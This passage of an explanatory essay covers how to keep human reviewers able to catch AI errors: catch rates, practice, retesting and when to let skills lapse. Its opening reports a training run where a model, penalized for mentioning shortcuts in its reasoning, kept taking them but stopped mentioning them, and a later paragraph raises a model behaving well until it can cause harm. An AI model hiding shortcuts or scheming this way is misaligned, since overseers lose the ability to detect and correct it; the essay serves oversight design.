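Many developers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning the models write as they work. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes how training can make this monitoring less useful. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

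If a monitor can catch a shortcut only when the model mentions it, and 11.2% of shortcuts go unmentioned, the monitor can catch at most 88.8% of them. If 36.4% go unmentioned, the same monitor can catch at most 63.6%. A company that counted only the shortcuts its model mentioned would have seen a 61% improvement.

Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Other developers could make the same mistake without noticing, so a catch rate that depends on a model's openness should no longer count once the developer trains the model further. To measure it again, the developer needs tasks where it can detect shortcuts without the model's help, for instance by inspecting the finished code.

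### Practice, retesting and expiry dates

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate audits of how doctors perform with and without it. If doctors practice on real patients, some of those patients may lose the benefit of the AI. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. At those rates, a hospital that turned the AI off for 100 patients would find adenomas in about eight fewer of them. The true loss may be smaller, because some doctors in the trials may have done worse without AI after getting used to it, as Budzyń and colleagues suggest. Simulation avoids the risk to patients, but the hospital then has to show that the simulated cases are varied enough to preserve the skill.

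Other industries already require recent practice. Gan and Gan describe the US rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Those who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours before they resume, and all operators take an operating test each year. An employer could set similar rules for people who review AI output, but should base the minimum amount of practice on how many errors the reviewers need to detect. The employer also has to record the practice. US regulators encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often, but an auditor later found that the regulators lacked a good way to determine how often pilots did so.

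Retesting takes time, and doctors who catch enough errors can still fail by chance. Passing a test of 61 doctors that allows two misses shows a catch rate of at least 90%, but doctors who catch 97% of errors would fail it about 28% of the time. A clinic that retests every quarter should therefore expect to lose its credit occasionally through bad luck, unless it pays for larger tests.

Between tests, the credit needs an expiry date, which the formula for the reserve can supply. Reviewers who detect 96% of errors unaided and lose 10% of their skill a month will fall to 90% after three months, so the credit should expire by then. If they lose only 2% a month, it can last more than 15 months. DeepMind's safety case had a rough time limit, since it covered "immediate successors" released within four months. Its external reviewers objected that this limit was informal and not tied to anything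 measurable. They want safety cases to state which model version and uses they cover, and which events should prompt a new assessment.

For human review, those events could include the following:

| Event | Why the old catch rate may not hold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model | It may make different errors and disclose less | Test reviewers on the new model's errors |
| More output or fewer staff | Reviewers have less time for each output | Limit the volume, or retest at the new pace |
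| New use for the same model | Nobody has tested reviewers on its errors | Give no credit for review of that use yet |
| Unexplained drop in corrections | Reviewers may be reading less carefully | Audit the AI's original outputs |
| Long period without practice | Reviewers may have lost skill | Test them without the AI |

These rules are harder to follow when models are updated often. If a developer releases a new scribe every eight weeks and each test takes four, a clinic that updates immediately has a valid catch rate only half the time. The clinic can instead keep using the old version while it tests the new one on recorded visits, but its doctors then get each new version at least four weeks late.

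### When it may be better to let the skill go

All this may take more work than proving that the AI is safe without human review. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says they no longer need to, because surgeons can handle many of those complications without open surgery. If hospitals had made every surgeon keep practicing the old operation, much of that effort would have been wasted.

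The same could be true of AI scribes. Suppose a scribe could be allowed to make a certain error in 1% of notes if doctors reliably caught 90% of those errors, but in only 0.1% if nobody checked. To show the lower rate with 95% confidence, auditors would have to check 2,995 notes instead of 299 and find no such error. At ten minutes a note, that takes about 500 hours instead of 50. Keeping 61 doctors in practice at catching the error, at two hours each a month, takes 1,464 hours a year. Every other clinic would also have to do this for its own doctors, while one audit could serve all the clinics that work under similar conditions.

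Gan and Gan accept that an organization may need little or no human reserve if it has another good checker or can safely postpone decisions. In their simulation, the organization with the strong checker would pay about 15% more to ensure its reviewers could always detect at least half of all errors during a failure. That may be too much for a service the organization can suspend.

The argument for letting people lose the skill is much weaker if the AI isn't reliable enough to pass the stricter test, or if nobody knows how to test it. A company can't yet rule out scheming by auditing 3,000 of a frontier model's outputs, because the model might behave well until it has an opportunity to cause harm. In that case, staff who understand the model's work are among the company's few safeguards.

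Direct testing also depends on people who can recognize the AI's errors. If every doctor forgot how to judge a dose, nobody could audit the scribe. A small group of specialists could maintain that skill for many clinics, which would cost far less than maintaining it in every doctor.

The order of the steps also matters. If a clinic cancels its practice sessions in January but doesn't finish auditing the scribe until June, its patients may rely for five months on an unproven scribe and on doctors who are losing the ability to catch the scribe's mistakes.
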